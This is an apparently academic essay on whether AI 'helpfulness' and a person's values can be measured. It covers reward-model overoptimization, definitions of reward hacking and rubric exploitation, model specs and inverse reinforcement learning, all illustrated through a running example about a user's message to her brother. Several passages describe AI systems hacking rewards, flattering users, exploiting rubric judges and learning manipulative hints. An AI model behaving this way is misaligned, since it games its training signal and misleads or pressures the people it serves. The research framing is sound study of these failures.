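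A realist who thinks each user places one definite value on a tweet has to say that either the click or the survey answer is misleading, and these data don't show which. A simpler explanation is that a tweet can hold someone's attention without their endorsing it, and that attention and endorsement are both real attributes. An operationalist would treat the two as separate from the start. A constructivist would say that before the company can call clicks a bad measure, it has to decide whether "value to users" means what holds their attention or what they would choose on reflection.

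### An anchor for "value"

Two years before that study, Twitter had tried to make the decision explicit. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) describes a method for estimating the probability that a user valued a notification, given everything the user did with it. The method represents value as a latent variable, V, which is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not. Nobody observes V, and many different assumptions about it would fit the same clicks, so the method needs an anchor, which is one behaviour whose relation to value the designers take as known. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

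The method works roughly as follows, with invented numbers.

1. The designers draw a network showing which behaviours depend on which. A user has to open a notification before replying to it, for example. Value affects every behaviour except whether the user happens to look at the notifications tab.
2. They compare notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones that an algorithm chose. They assume that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose users clicked on 10% of the random notifications and 20% of the chosen ones. Then they click on 10% of notifications they don't value and 30% of those they do, so 75% of the clicks on chosen notifications were on valued ones.
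3. They use the anchor to interpret other behaviour. Out of 1,000 clicked notifications, users valued 750 and didn't value 250. Suppose they pressed "See less often" on 50 of the 250 and replied to one of those 50. If the 50 are typical, users replied to five of the 250. If they replied to 80 of the 1,000 altogether, the other 75 replies were to valued notifications, so a reply implies a 94% chance of value.

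The calculation depends on three assumptions about the anchor. Pressing the button must provide evidence about value whatever else the user did, it must not influence the other behaviours in the network, and it must be equally strong evidence whether or not the user clicked on the notification first. The second step also assumes that people who value a notification behave the same way whether or not Twitter sent it at random. Milli and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail because an algorithm trained to attract clicks may get more of them for reasons unrelated to value.

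Using three days of real data, the method gave a 65% chance that a user valued a notification if they clicked on it, and 93% if they replied. The designers chose the overall share of valued notifications themselves, so these probabilities aren't literal estimates. The second step is sensitive to such choices. In the invented example, if users had valued a fifth of the random notifications, the same click rates would imply that 92% of clicks were on valued ones, instead of 75%.

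The network matters just as much. In an earlier version, a click implied only a 32% chance that the user valued the notification, and most behaviours seemed to be signs that the user did not. Milli and colleagues found that people often open a notification before deciding to press "See less often". When they added that link to the network, the figure for clicks rose to 65%. The link is plausible, but they looked for it because the first results didn't fit their expectations about value. Investigators refined the thermometer in a similar way.

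Milli and colleagues treat the link between a button and value as something people can discover, although they write, in what sounds like operationalism, that the anchor and the network are together "what gives 'value' its meaning", and that designers can vary its meaning by changing them. If the button defined value, nobody could discover that people press it on notifications they value, because that would be true by definition. Milli and colleagues reject Twitter's "favourite" button as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. They also want to check the results against surveys, and to revise the measure if using it leads more people to complain or leave.

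Milli and colleagues' position is closest to constructivism. The designers choose which notion of value to pursue, but can still measure it badly. A realist could use the same method, but would say that the anchor helps locate value and doesn't define it, as freezing water helped people locate a point on the temperature scale. The difference would matter if Twitter tried two anchors and got different rankings of notifications. The realist would ask which anchor was faulty. Milli and colleagues could say that each anchor had given "value" a slightly different meaning, unless surveys or complaints gave evidence against one of the anchors.

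### After the purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied immediate and later satisfaction in an experiment where they set what counted as the right choice. They gave 200 people shopping tasks with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but hid the products' features. Participants questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated its service from 1 to 5. The researchers then told buyers whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

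Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the rest used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. In both cases, the training ratings came from a language model instead of people. The researchers also calculated a "true utility" for each participant. It was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when a suitable one was available for $400 scored 0.8.

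| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally pleased with the two chatbots at first, although one served them much worse. Liang and colleagues found that the first ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but they found no significant correlation for the other. The participants had answered the same question on the same scale, so whether an immediate rating is a good measure can depend on the assistant being rated. A developer who validates a rating scale with one model can't assume it will work with the next.

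A realist would say that many of the first ratings were mistaken because they rested on false beliefs about the products. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. An operationalist can agree that the buyer's belief was false, but has to treat the two ratings and the utility score as measures of three different things. Liang and colleagues define an answer's utility, and so its helpfulness, by its real-world consequences. That definition is reasonable for a shop, but it isn't the only reasonable one. A participant might give a high first rating because the service was quick and polite, and could stand by that rating after discovering that the television was unsuitable.

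The experiment has an independent standard because the researchers wrote the requirements. They also decided that an unsuitable purchase is exactly as bad as the best purchase is good, even for a buyer who can return it. Ruth had no list of requirements to check her brother's silence against.

### The pain people feel and the pain they remember

Kahneman distinguished experienced utility, which is how good or bad each moment feels at the time, from remembered utility, which is how good or bad the whole episode seems afterwards. The two can conflict even when nobody has misled anyone.

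In 1993, Kahneman and three colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people kept the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds and then for 30 more, while the water warmed by about one degree. The extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant, so the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. But when asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. Later studies of medical procedures found that patients' memories depended mainly on the worst moment and the end, and hardly at all on how long the procedure lasted.

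If we call choosing the longer trial a mistake because it adds up to more pain, we are assuming that the pain scale has a real zero. Suppose someone's pain is 8 out of 10 for the first 60 seconds and 7 for the next 30. The totals are 480 for the short trial and 690 for the long one. If we subtract 7.5 from every score, the totals become 30 and 15, and the longer trial looks better. Interval scales allow that subtraction, so they can't support totals for episodes of different lengths. "No pain at all" is a plausible zero for pain, but it is harder to find one for satisfaction with a conversation.

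A memory can be wrong about the past. If a patient says that a procedure hardly hurt, but their ratings during it averaged 8, the ratings are better evidence of how it felt. The realist can say that both attributes are real and that the memory is inaccurate about one of them. But someone can know exactly how the longer trial felt and still prefer to have it as a memory. This preference is a present attitude towards a past event, and the earlier ratings can't show that it is mistaken.

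Operationalists would expect moment-by-moment ratings and later ones to measure different things, and Kahneman's two names fit that view. A constructivist would ask what the measure is for. A doctor who wants to reduce suffering might use the ratings made during the procedure, while one who wants patients to return for their next appointment might care more about their memories. Kahneman at first gave experienced utility priority as a measure of well-being, but in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) he argued that such a measure has to include both experience and memory, because people care about what they remember as well as what they feel at the time.

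Ruth's regret may include both a report of how she felt and an attitude toward what she did. If she says she felt uneasy as soon as she sent the message, a cheerful text she sent a friend that afternoon would be evidence against her report. But if she says the money wasn't worth the silence, she is expressing an attitude, which nothing she felt that afternoon could contradict. If her brother starts calling again after a year, she might be glad she sent the message. Her later judgement would draw on more facts, but she would also have had a year to get used to what happened, and a developer could not determine from further measurements how much of the change came from each.

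## What does each position imply for reward models?

A developer has to train the assistant on something, whether or not Ruth's regret is the better verdict. Suppose the developer uses the reward model that scores the firm draft at 1.5. Training will push the assistant towards drafts that score above 1.5, so how the developer interprets that score matters.

### An instrument with errors

A realist would treat the reward model as a measuring instrument and try to find the size and direction of its errors. One check is whether its forecasts are calibrated. When it predicts that 73% of raters will choose a draft, about 73% should. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 report only how often a reward model picks the better answer. A model that assigns 99% probability to every choice can do as well on such a benchmark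 as a calibrated one, even though it exaggerates the score differences that are then used in training.

A reward model that perfectly predicts raters' choices can still give biased estimates of helpfulness, so the realist also wants to compare its scores with better judgements. The developer could pay mediators to spend an hour on each of 300 drafts, and lawyers to check the legal claims. If the reward model adds 0.4 for every extra 100 words and the mediators see no benefit in the length, the developer can subtract that amount.

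The realist might also measure different attributes with different instruments. Gehrmann tested a 2022 evaluation tool, built only for translation, on hard comparisons between two translations. From English to Chinese, it agreed with human raters on which was better 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a much larger general model. From Chinese to English, it agreed only 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o, so specialised instruments need checking too.

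Finally, the realist would report uncertainty. The developer could train five reward models on different samples of the same choices and measure how much their scores for the firm draft vary. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists such ensembles among the common defences against overoptimization. But if the raters share a bias, all five models will share it too, and their agreement will make the developer too sure of the result.

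### A result with a label

An operationalist would want the developer to name the procedure behind the score whenever they report it, as Vessonen recommends, rather than correct the score towards true helpfulness. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly want researchers to match each claim about alignment to the level at which they collected the evidence, which may be the model, its answers to fixed prompts, its interactions with users, or a whole system at work in an organisation. They imagine two medical systems built on the same model. One passes each question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone would give the same result for both systems, although the second is clearly safer to ask about a drug interaction.

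The operationalist would also retest the reward model whenever the developer uses it in a new setting, including during training, as the assistant's drafts become less like the ones raters compared.

Gehrmann doubts that general benchmarks can compare reward models when the models also score things like refusals and offensive language, because those scores reflect one organisation's policies. An operationalist would expect this, because two companies with different rules about refusals use different procedures and therefore measure different quantities.

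### A standard that people can revise

A constructivist would ask who wrote the raters' instructions and how anyone could change them. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that developers should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be sacrificed, and that institutions have to keep answering these questions after the system is in use. LaCroix separates three sources of misalignment: a badly specified objective, people's inability to see what the system is doing, and conflict among the people whose interests count. The third can exist without the other two, as when an assistant serves a user perfectly and explains everything it did, but treats the user's brother badly.

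In practice, the developer would publish what "helpful" covers, name the people who decided it, and say in advance what would reopen the decision. For example, the decision might be reopened if mediators reject more than a tenth of the drafts that the reward model scores highest. Without such a condition, a developer can count good results as successes while treating every bad one as a reason to revise the standard.

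LaCroix doesn't fully replace the realist's question, because on this account an objective is misaligned when it differs from the "true objective" of the people the system works for. Institutions can settle whose objective counts, but someone still has to find out what Ruth's objective was, if she had a definite one.

### Overoptimization when the answer is known

Training tends to find answers that the reward model overrates, which makes overoptimization a hard test for all three approaches. To observe it, researchers need to know the reward model's errors, and collecting enough human judgements is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using another reward model in place of human judges.

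Their "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. In both cases the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. These formulas fitted the gold score:

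Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The original model's average gold score is set to 0. A larger α makes the score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it fall sooner. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, picking the best of 16 answers gives d = 1.35 and a gold score of about 0.99. The score peaks at 1.25 with the best of 1,400 answers. It falls to 1.16 with the best of 60,000, because by then selection favors features that raise the proxy score but not the gold score.

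Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

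Noise alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Answers that score 2 points above the proxy mean will then average 1 point above the gold mean. Half of the apparent gain disappears, but more optimization still raises the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer.

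This experimental design is still in use, though the original models are long out of date. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. They proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that the possible gain grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Increasing the number of comparisons a hundredfold, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises the square root of the logarithm by only about a quarter. In their experiments, the square root of the logarithm fitted the peak gold scores closely, although the logarithm itself fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy. A developer could use the result to decide how far to optimize with a given amount of data. The paper leaves tests with human preferences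 to future work.

These experiments show how a proxy fails when there is a definite target, so a realist might cite them as evidence that optimizing a proxy harms a true one. They can't show that helpfulness is a definite target, because the researchers supplied the target themselves. The gold score exists whether or not anyone trains a proxy, and it is a definite number for every answer, so the design assumes existence, determinacy and quantity. The gold labels contain no errors from misread questions, and the gold rankings never form a loop. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the gap between labels and what people intend as the main limitation of their work.

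### What counts as hacking a reward?

Reward hacking is the general term for doing well on a proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a strict definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two reward functions are hackable if, for some pair of behaviours A and B, one function scores A higher on average and the other scores B higher. Suppose a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but rewards the robot only for the attic. The robot earns more for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but the owner would prefer to have those two rooms clean.

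Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may behave in any way, including at random, then any two reward functions will rank some pair of behaviors in opposite orders, unless they rank all behaviors identically or one of them scores all behaviors equally. A proxy can therefore favor the worse behavior even if it ranks every individual answer correctly. Suppose the true values of the firm, gentle and joke drafts are 10, 6 and 0, and the proxy scores them 10, 4 and 0. An assistant that tosses a coin between the firm draft and the joke averages 5 on both scales. The proxy scores it higher than an assistant that always writes the gentle draft (5 versus 4), but its true value is lower (5 versus 6).

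This example works only if the sizes of the differences between the true values are meaningful. If Ruth merely ranks the three drafts, there may be no fact about whether a coin toss between the best and the worst beats the middle one. The definition therefore assumes that the target has the structure of a quantity. Skalse and colleagues caution that hackable rewards needn't lead to hacking in practice. They add that their definition may be too strict, since it counts harmless behaviour that a system would never discover by optimizing the proxy.

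*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which is how the system behaves before optimization. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times while cars behave like human drivers. But a system that optimizes speed learns to block the slip roads, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars trying to join it wait indefinitely.

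On this definition, the best-of-60,000 result above isn't hacking, because the gold score of 1.16, though below the peak of 1.25, is still well above the original model's 0. Skalse and colleagues would call the two rewards hackable, Gao and colleagues would say the model is overoptimized, and Laidlaw and colleagues would say the user is better off than before. These descriptions differ because the three groups set different thresholds, not because they disagree about any result.

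The later definition is more realistic about why people choose proxies, but it relies even more openly on a true reward, because the developer needs one to calculate a correlation. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward. They didn't train a system directly on it because they found that it "could be hacked with enough optimization pressure". Their own definition makes this impossible, since maximizing a reward can't lower that same reward. They must have been judging the answers by some further standard, presumably their own sense of a good answer. A realist would say that the larger reward model was itself a proxy for this sense.

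### Goodhart's law without a true target

Goodhart's law states that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A realist can say that a reward model's score was a good measure of helpfulness until it became the target, but someone who doubts that helpfulness exists independently needs another way to describe what changed.

The best operationalist version compares procedures. If two procedures usually agree, training a system to do well on one of them tends to make them stop agreeing. Suppose thumbs-ups and mediators' grades rise and fall together in ordinary conversations. The developer then trains on thumbs-ups, and their share rises from 70% to 85% while the average grade falls from 3.1 to 2.6. Anyone can observe this without a view about true helpfulness. The two procedures also met Bridgman's condition for sharing a name before training, and no longer do. Skalse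 and colleagues' definition suits this reading surprisingly well because it is symmetrical, so either reward can be treated as the true one.

That symmetry is also the weakness of the operationalist version. If the developer had trained on grades and the thumbs-ups had fallen, the description would be the same with "grades" and "thumbs-ups" swapped, so the operationalist can't say that training made the answers worse. A moderate operationalist could add a purpose and say that thumbs-ups used to predict whether users came back and now don't, which is enough for a company that only wants users to come back.

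A constructivist can say that people agree on a standard, training rewards an imperfect reading of it, and the system learns to give answers that satisfy that reading but that careful people applying the standard would reject. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users fits this description, since OpenAI's published standard already discouraged sycophancy.

But optimization also turns up cases that the standard never covered. Suppose the assistant learns that messages get money back faster if they hint that Ruth might tell their mother, and the standard has no rule about such hints. The developer may well decide, with good reason, that the hints are unhelpful, but until then it is hard to say that the reward model mismeasured anything. Some of what looks like overoptimization shows that the target was unfinished. A developer who treats every such case as measurement error will keep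 collecting ratings when they need to decide what counts as helpful.

The realist's best reply comes from extreme cases. Laidlaw and colleagues note that a language model that optimizes a learned reward for long enough produces nonsense. We can tell that nonsense doesn't help Ruth without a committee deciding so, and it wouldn't help her even if every rater had been trained to reward it. This seems right, and a strict operationalist would have difficulty explaining it. It shows that some answers really are worse than others, but not that the firm draft's 1.5 and the gentle draft's 0.5 estimate two points on a real scale, because nonsense is worse than both drafts on any sensible weighting.

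### Does a rubric measure quality or define it?

Developers increasingly replace the single score with a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, usually working from a reference answer. In one version of their method, each criterion has a weight, such as 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional. The reward is the combined weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the combined weight of all the criteria.

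A rubric's scores can be exact while the winner depends on one person's choice of label. A rubric for Ruth's message might make it essential (weight 1.0) to state the sum owed, important (0.7 each) to set a date for repayment and to let her brother reply without losing face, and optional (0.3) to end warmly. The firm draft meets the first two criteria and scores 1.7/2.7, or 0.63. The gentle draft meets all but the date and scores 2.0/2.7, or 0.74. If someone relabels saving face as optional, the total weight falls to 2.3 and the firm draft wins by 0.74 to 0.70.

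Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics worked best when the judge saw the whole list and gave one overall mark, so that the judge weighs the criteria implicitly. A model trained this way scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 23.9% for one trained on a judge's overall mark without a rubric. The score fell to 32.0% when the rubrics were written without a reference answer. They take this to show that expert guidance matters. But HealthBench scores answers against rubrics that doctors wrote, so it tests whether training on one set of criteria helps a model meet another. The models also improved on multiple-choice science questions, which have correct answers, and this is better evidence that the rubrics taught them something besides writing to a checklist.

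*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separates two ways rubric-based training can fail. The judge may credit an answer with meeting a criterion it doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

To find the first kind of failure, they trained models with either a weak or a strong judge and compared the judge's decisions with those of three leading models. They looked at criteria that the judge had just started marking as met during training. With the weak judge, all three leading models rejected 39% of these decisions in medicine early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Often a criterion had two requirements and the judge marked it as met when only one was satisfied.

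For the second kind, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three leading models judge answers with and without the medical rubrics. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about 1 point more complete than the original's, but nearly 1 point less accurate and nearly 3 points less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. The researchers think this imbalance is a likely cause, though they haven't tested it by changing the weights.

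A strict operationalist who defines quality as the judge's score must deny that anything went wrong in either case. If the rubric's text is the definition, the weak judge made mistakes but the strong judge's preference for long, complete answers was correct. Only someone who thinks the rubric was meant to capture something beyond its text can call both cases failures. Mahmoud and colleagues take this view, but describe their panel of judges as "not ground truth". The judges' overall impressions are another procedure, and language models have known biases as judges. The loss of accuracy is the firmest part of the result, since whether a medical claim is false doesn't depend on anyone's rubric, but it is less clear how much accuracy a reader should give up for completeness.

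Most newer work also treats rubrics as fallible. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calls a stronger judge's score the best available estimate of true quality, and randomly leaves out some criteria during training so that the model can't learn to exploit a fixed list. *RubricArmor* describes how to repair faulty rubrics before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training when the model starts to exploit them, for example by offering empty assurances instead of the required content. These revisions have to preserve the original rubric's intent. A constructivist would recommend something similar, because the intent gives the developer something to revise towards without appeal to a perfect score. The intent helps less when the rubric's writers never considered the case or wanted different things.

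Gehrmann adds that rubrics need clear definitions, and that researchers define even popular terms like "hallucination rate" in very different ways. Two developers could publish the same criterion, "contains no hallucinations", and train their models to do different things.

### Written rules for behaviour

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior" and says OpenAI wants AI that more people can help shape. This language is constructivist, because people shape things by making decisions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version in which the default conversational style was "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and could be adapted. "Helpful" here partly describes a manner, which a company can choose.

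In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document in "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI", making faithfulness to human intent its foundation. Within boundaries that OpenAI sets, its models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of that. A signal can mislead, so this wording implies that there is something behind Ruth's request that the assistant can get right or wrong. OpenAI decides the boundaries, but the model has to find out what Ruth values. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, on the grounds that more capable models need judgement in cases that instructions don't cover.

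Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models divides the work in a similar way. It asks Claude to look past the literal request to the person's deeper goals and well-being, and to encourage only the kinds of reliance the person would endorse on reflection. That treats a good part of helpfulness as a fact about the user. But Anthropic decides other matters itself. It ranks safety and ethics above helpfulness, sets how much weight to give the businesses that deploy Claude, and expects to revise the document.

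Neither company defines helpfulness by ratings, and an operationalist would object that neither document contains a test. "What Ruth would endorse on reflection" isn't a procedure. Before training on it, a developer has to turn it into rating instructions or a rubric, and then the failures that Mahmoud and colleagues describe can return. Still, when a company publishes its standard, outsiders can use it to say that a reward model is wrong, which they can't do with a private score.

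### The same warning, three responses

Suppose that halfway through training, the reward model's scores are still rising but mediators' grades for the assistant's drafts have started to fall. All three positions support pausing to investigate, though a strict operationalist can say only that the two measures have diverged. The positions also agree on much of how the developer should prepare. The developer should keep at least one measure out of training so that a divergence like this can be detected. It should also collect new judgements of the assistant's current drafts, publish the instructions that raters followed, and report accuracy and tact separately before combining them.

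What the developer does next depends on the position.

| | Realist | Operationalist | Constructivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the falling grades mean | The reward model probably overrates these drafts, unless the mediators are wrong | Two procedures that used to agree no longer do | Either the reward model misreads the standard, or the standard doesn't cover these drafts |
| What to do first | Look for the feature that fools the reward model, and correct for it | Report both results and narrow the claims | Check the drafts against the published standard, and take uncovered cases to the people who set it |
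| When to change the definition of "helpful" | When it picks out the wrong attribute | Whenever another definition is more useful, under a new name | At an agreed review, for reasons other than the score |
| What more ratings can achieve | A better estimate of helpfulness | A more precise result for these raters | A better estimate, once people have settled what to estimate |

The disagreement matters most for how the developer spends its budget. If the drafts now contain wrong court deadlines, the realist's plan is right, and the developer should pay for lawyers and better error checks. If the drafts recover the money faster and leave more brothers silent, more careful judges may only confirm both effects. The developer would then do better to pay to ask people like Ruth, and people like her brother, which outcome the assistant should aim for. A developer who doesn't know which kind of case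 it is can check whether the mediators agree once they have the same facts. If they do, the reward model is probably missing something they can all see. If they don't, the developer should find out what they disagree about before training on their average.

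## What does each position imply for learning a person's values?

Instead of scoring drafts, the developer could try to learn what Ruth values and let the assistant work out which message serves her best. The usual methods assume that Ruth has a fixed reward function and that the assistant's only difficulty is finding out what it is.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and an algorithm finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates the reward function from behaviour. For example, if Ruth turns down paid overtime every Sunday to visit her brother, a function that values the visit above the pay explains her behaviour better than one that values the pay above the visit.

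People make mistakes, so many versions assume only that Ruth chooses better options more often. In the "Boltzmann-rational" model, her chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × reward), where β measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores multiplied by β. The model handles random slips well, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it treats repeated mistakes as preferences. If Ruth sends a harsh message whenever she is tired, and regrets it every time, the algorithm will infer that she likes sending them.

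In an assistance game, the machine acts alongside a person as well as observing them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Both the person and the machine try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so the machine has a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

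Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that sending the firm draft is worth 5 to Ruth and a 40% chance that it is worth −5. Sending it at once is worth 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Ruth knows which case it is, showing her the draft first is worth 3, because she will stop it in the bad case. But if she judges wrongly 40% of the time, showing her the draft is worth 1, the same as sending it at once. The assistant defers to Ruth because she has information that it lacks, so it has less reason to defer as it learns more about her or comes to trust her judgement less.

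Ruth may not know what she likes yet either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who have a fixed reward function but are still learning to act on it, such as someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. If that person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, an observer can learn which option is best by assuming that the latest choice is the best one. But the paper proves that no algorithm can reliably learn how much better it is. If someone ends up watching only thrillers, an observer can't tell whether they like comedies almost as much or far less. An observer can learn the sizes of the differences from someone who comes to know the rewards but keeps making Boltzmann-style mistakes, just as distances in the Bradley–Terry model can be estimated from disagreement among raters.

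### Three explanations of the same choices

To infer values from behaviour, an algorithm needs a theory of how people act on their values. Armstrong and Mindermann call this theory the planner, which maps a reward function to behaviour and accounts for people's biases. They prove that behaviour alone is not enough to separate the planner from the reward function.

Suppose Ruth always sends firm messages to her brother and gentle ones to her mother. The table gives three explanations for this. Each pair of rewards lists the reward for a firm message first.

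| Ruth is | Brother: firm, gentle | Mother: firm, gentle | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3, 1 | 0, 2 | She takes the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −3, −1 | 0, −2 | She takes the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | She follows a fixed habit, whatever the rewards |

All three predict the same messages, but each calls for different behavior from an assistant. If Ruth is rational, the assistant should help her do what she already does. If she is anti-rational, it should stop her, and if she is indifferent, nothing it does matters to her. Watching her for longer wouldn't show which one is right, because the proof assumes that the algorithm already has complete information about what she would do in every situation.

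Scientists often prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The anti-rational explanation takes little more than two extra minus signs. The indifferent one is about as short as any explanation can be, since it only lists what Ruth does and sets every reward to zero. A believable explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. They argue for this last claim informally but don't prove it. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the believable explanation was the shortest.

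Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An algorithm can't get these assumptions from behaviour. People must share some of them, because people often agree about what somebody else wants and when that person is being irrational.

### Are the values hidden or missing?

The proof shows that one kind of evidence can't settle what Ruth values, but another kind might. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She ends the hand by calling instead of folding. She may want the money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether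 it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. There is a fact about her motive, even though it is hidden. Checking a human brain would be harder, because we would first have to work out what its signals represent.

A realist can say that Ruth's values are hidden in the same way. This answers the anti-rational explanation well, since Ruth's brain presumably works differently when she seeks something and when she avoids it. But suppose she writes firm messages at night and gentle ones in the morning. She might want peace with her brother but lose her temper at night, or she might want her money but lose her nerve by morning. A complete scan of her brain might show only that her feelings differ between night and morning. Calling either mood the mistake would add a judgement that the scan doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann note that such judgements vary between cultures,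 between people, and even for one person at different times, so a theory of Ruth's errors partly reflects the judgements of whoever wrote it.

A strict operationalist would define "Ruth's values" as the reward function that a particular method produces from particular data. The operationalist could predict her next message perfectly but would have no reason to build an assistant that promotes the rational Ruth's rewards rather than the anti-rational Ruth's. A constructivist would treat some of the normative assumptions as decisions that help define the target and want Ruth to have a say in them.

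### The rational agent inside

Economists who study biased decisions face the same problem. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises a common approach that treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what people would have chosen without them. In one version, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. The doctor fits a model that includes known biases, such as giving extra weight to losses, then resets the bias parameters to those of a rational person and follows the corrected model. A value learner that corrects for Ruth's biases would do much the same.

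An inconsistency between choices doesn't show which choice was wrong. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. It seems irrational for the valuation to depend on the question, but the experiment doesn't show which price, if either, is correct.

Infante and colleagues argue that the approach imagines an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences inside a shell of faulty psychology. To test this idea, they describe Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his intelligence, memory, attention or self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If this knowledge doesn't make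 either option more valuable overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by choosing whichever is more prominent. Correcting all of Joe's errors might therefore leave no stable preference to discover.

They accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more for the same energy because the tariffs were confusing. Ruth would make a similar mistake if she relied on the wrong court deadline. A value learner can correct such errors without assuming she has a hidden exchange rate between money and phone calls.

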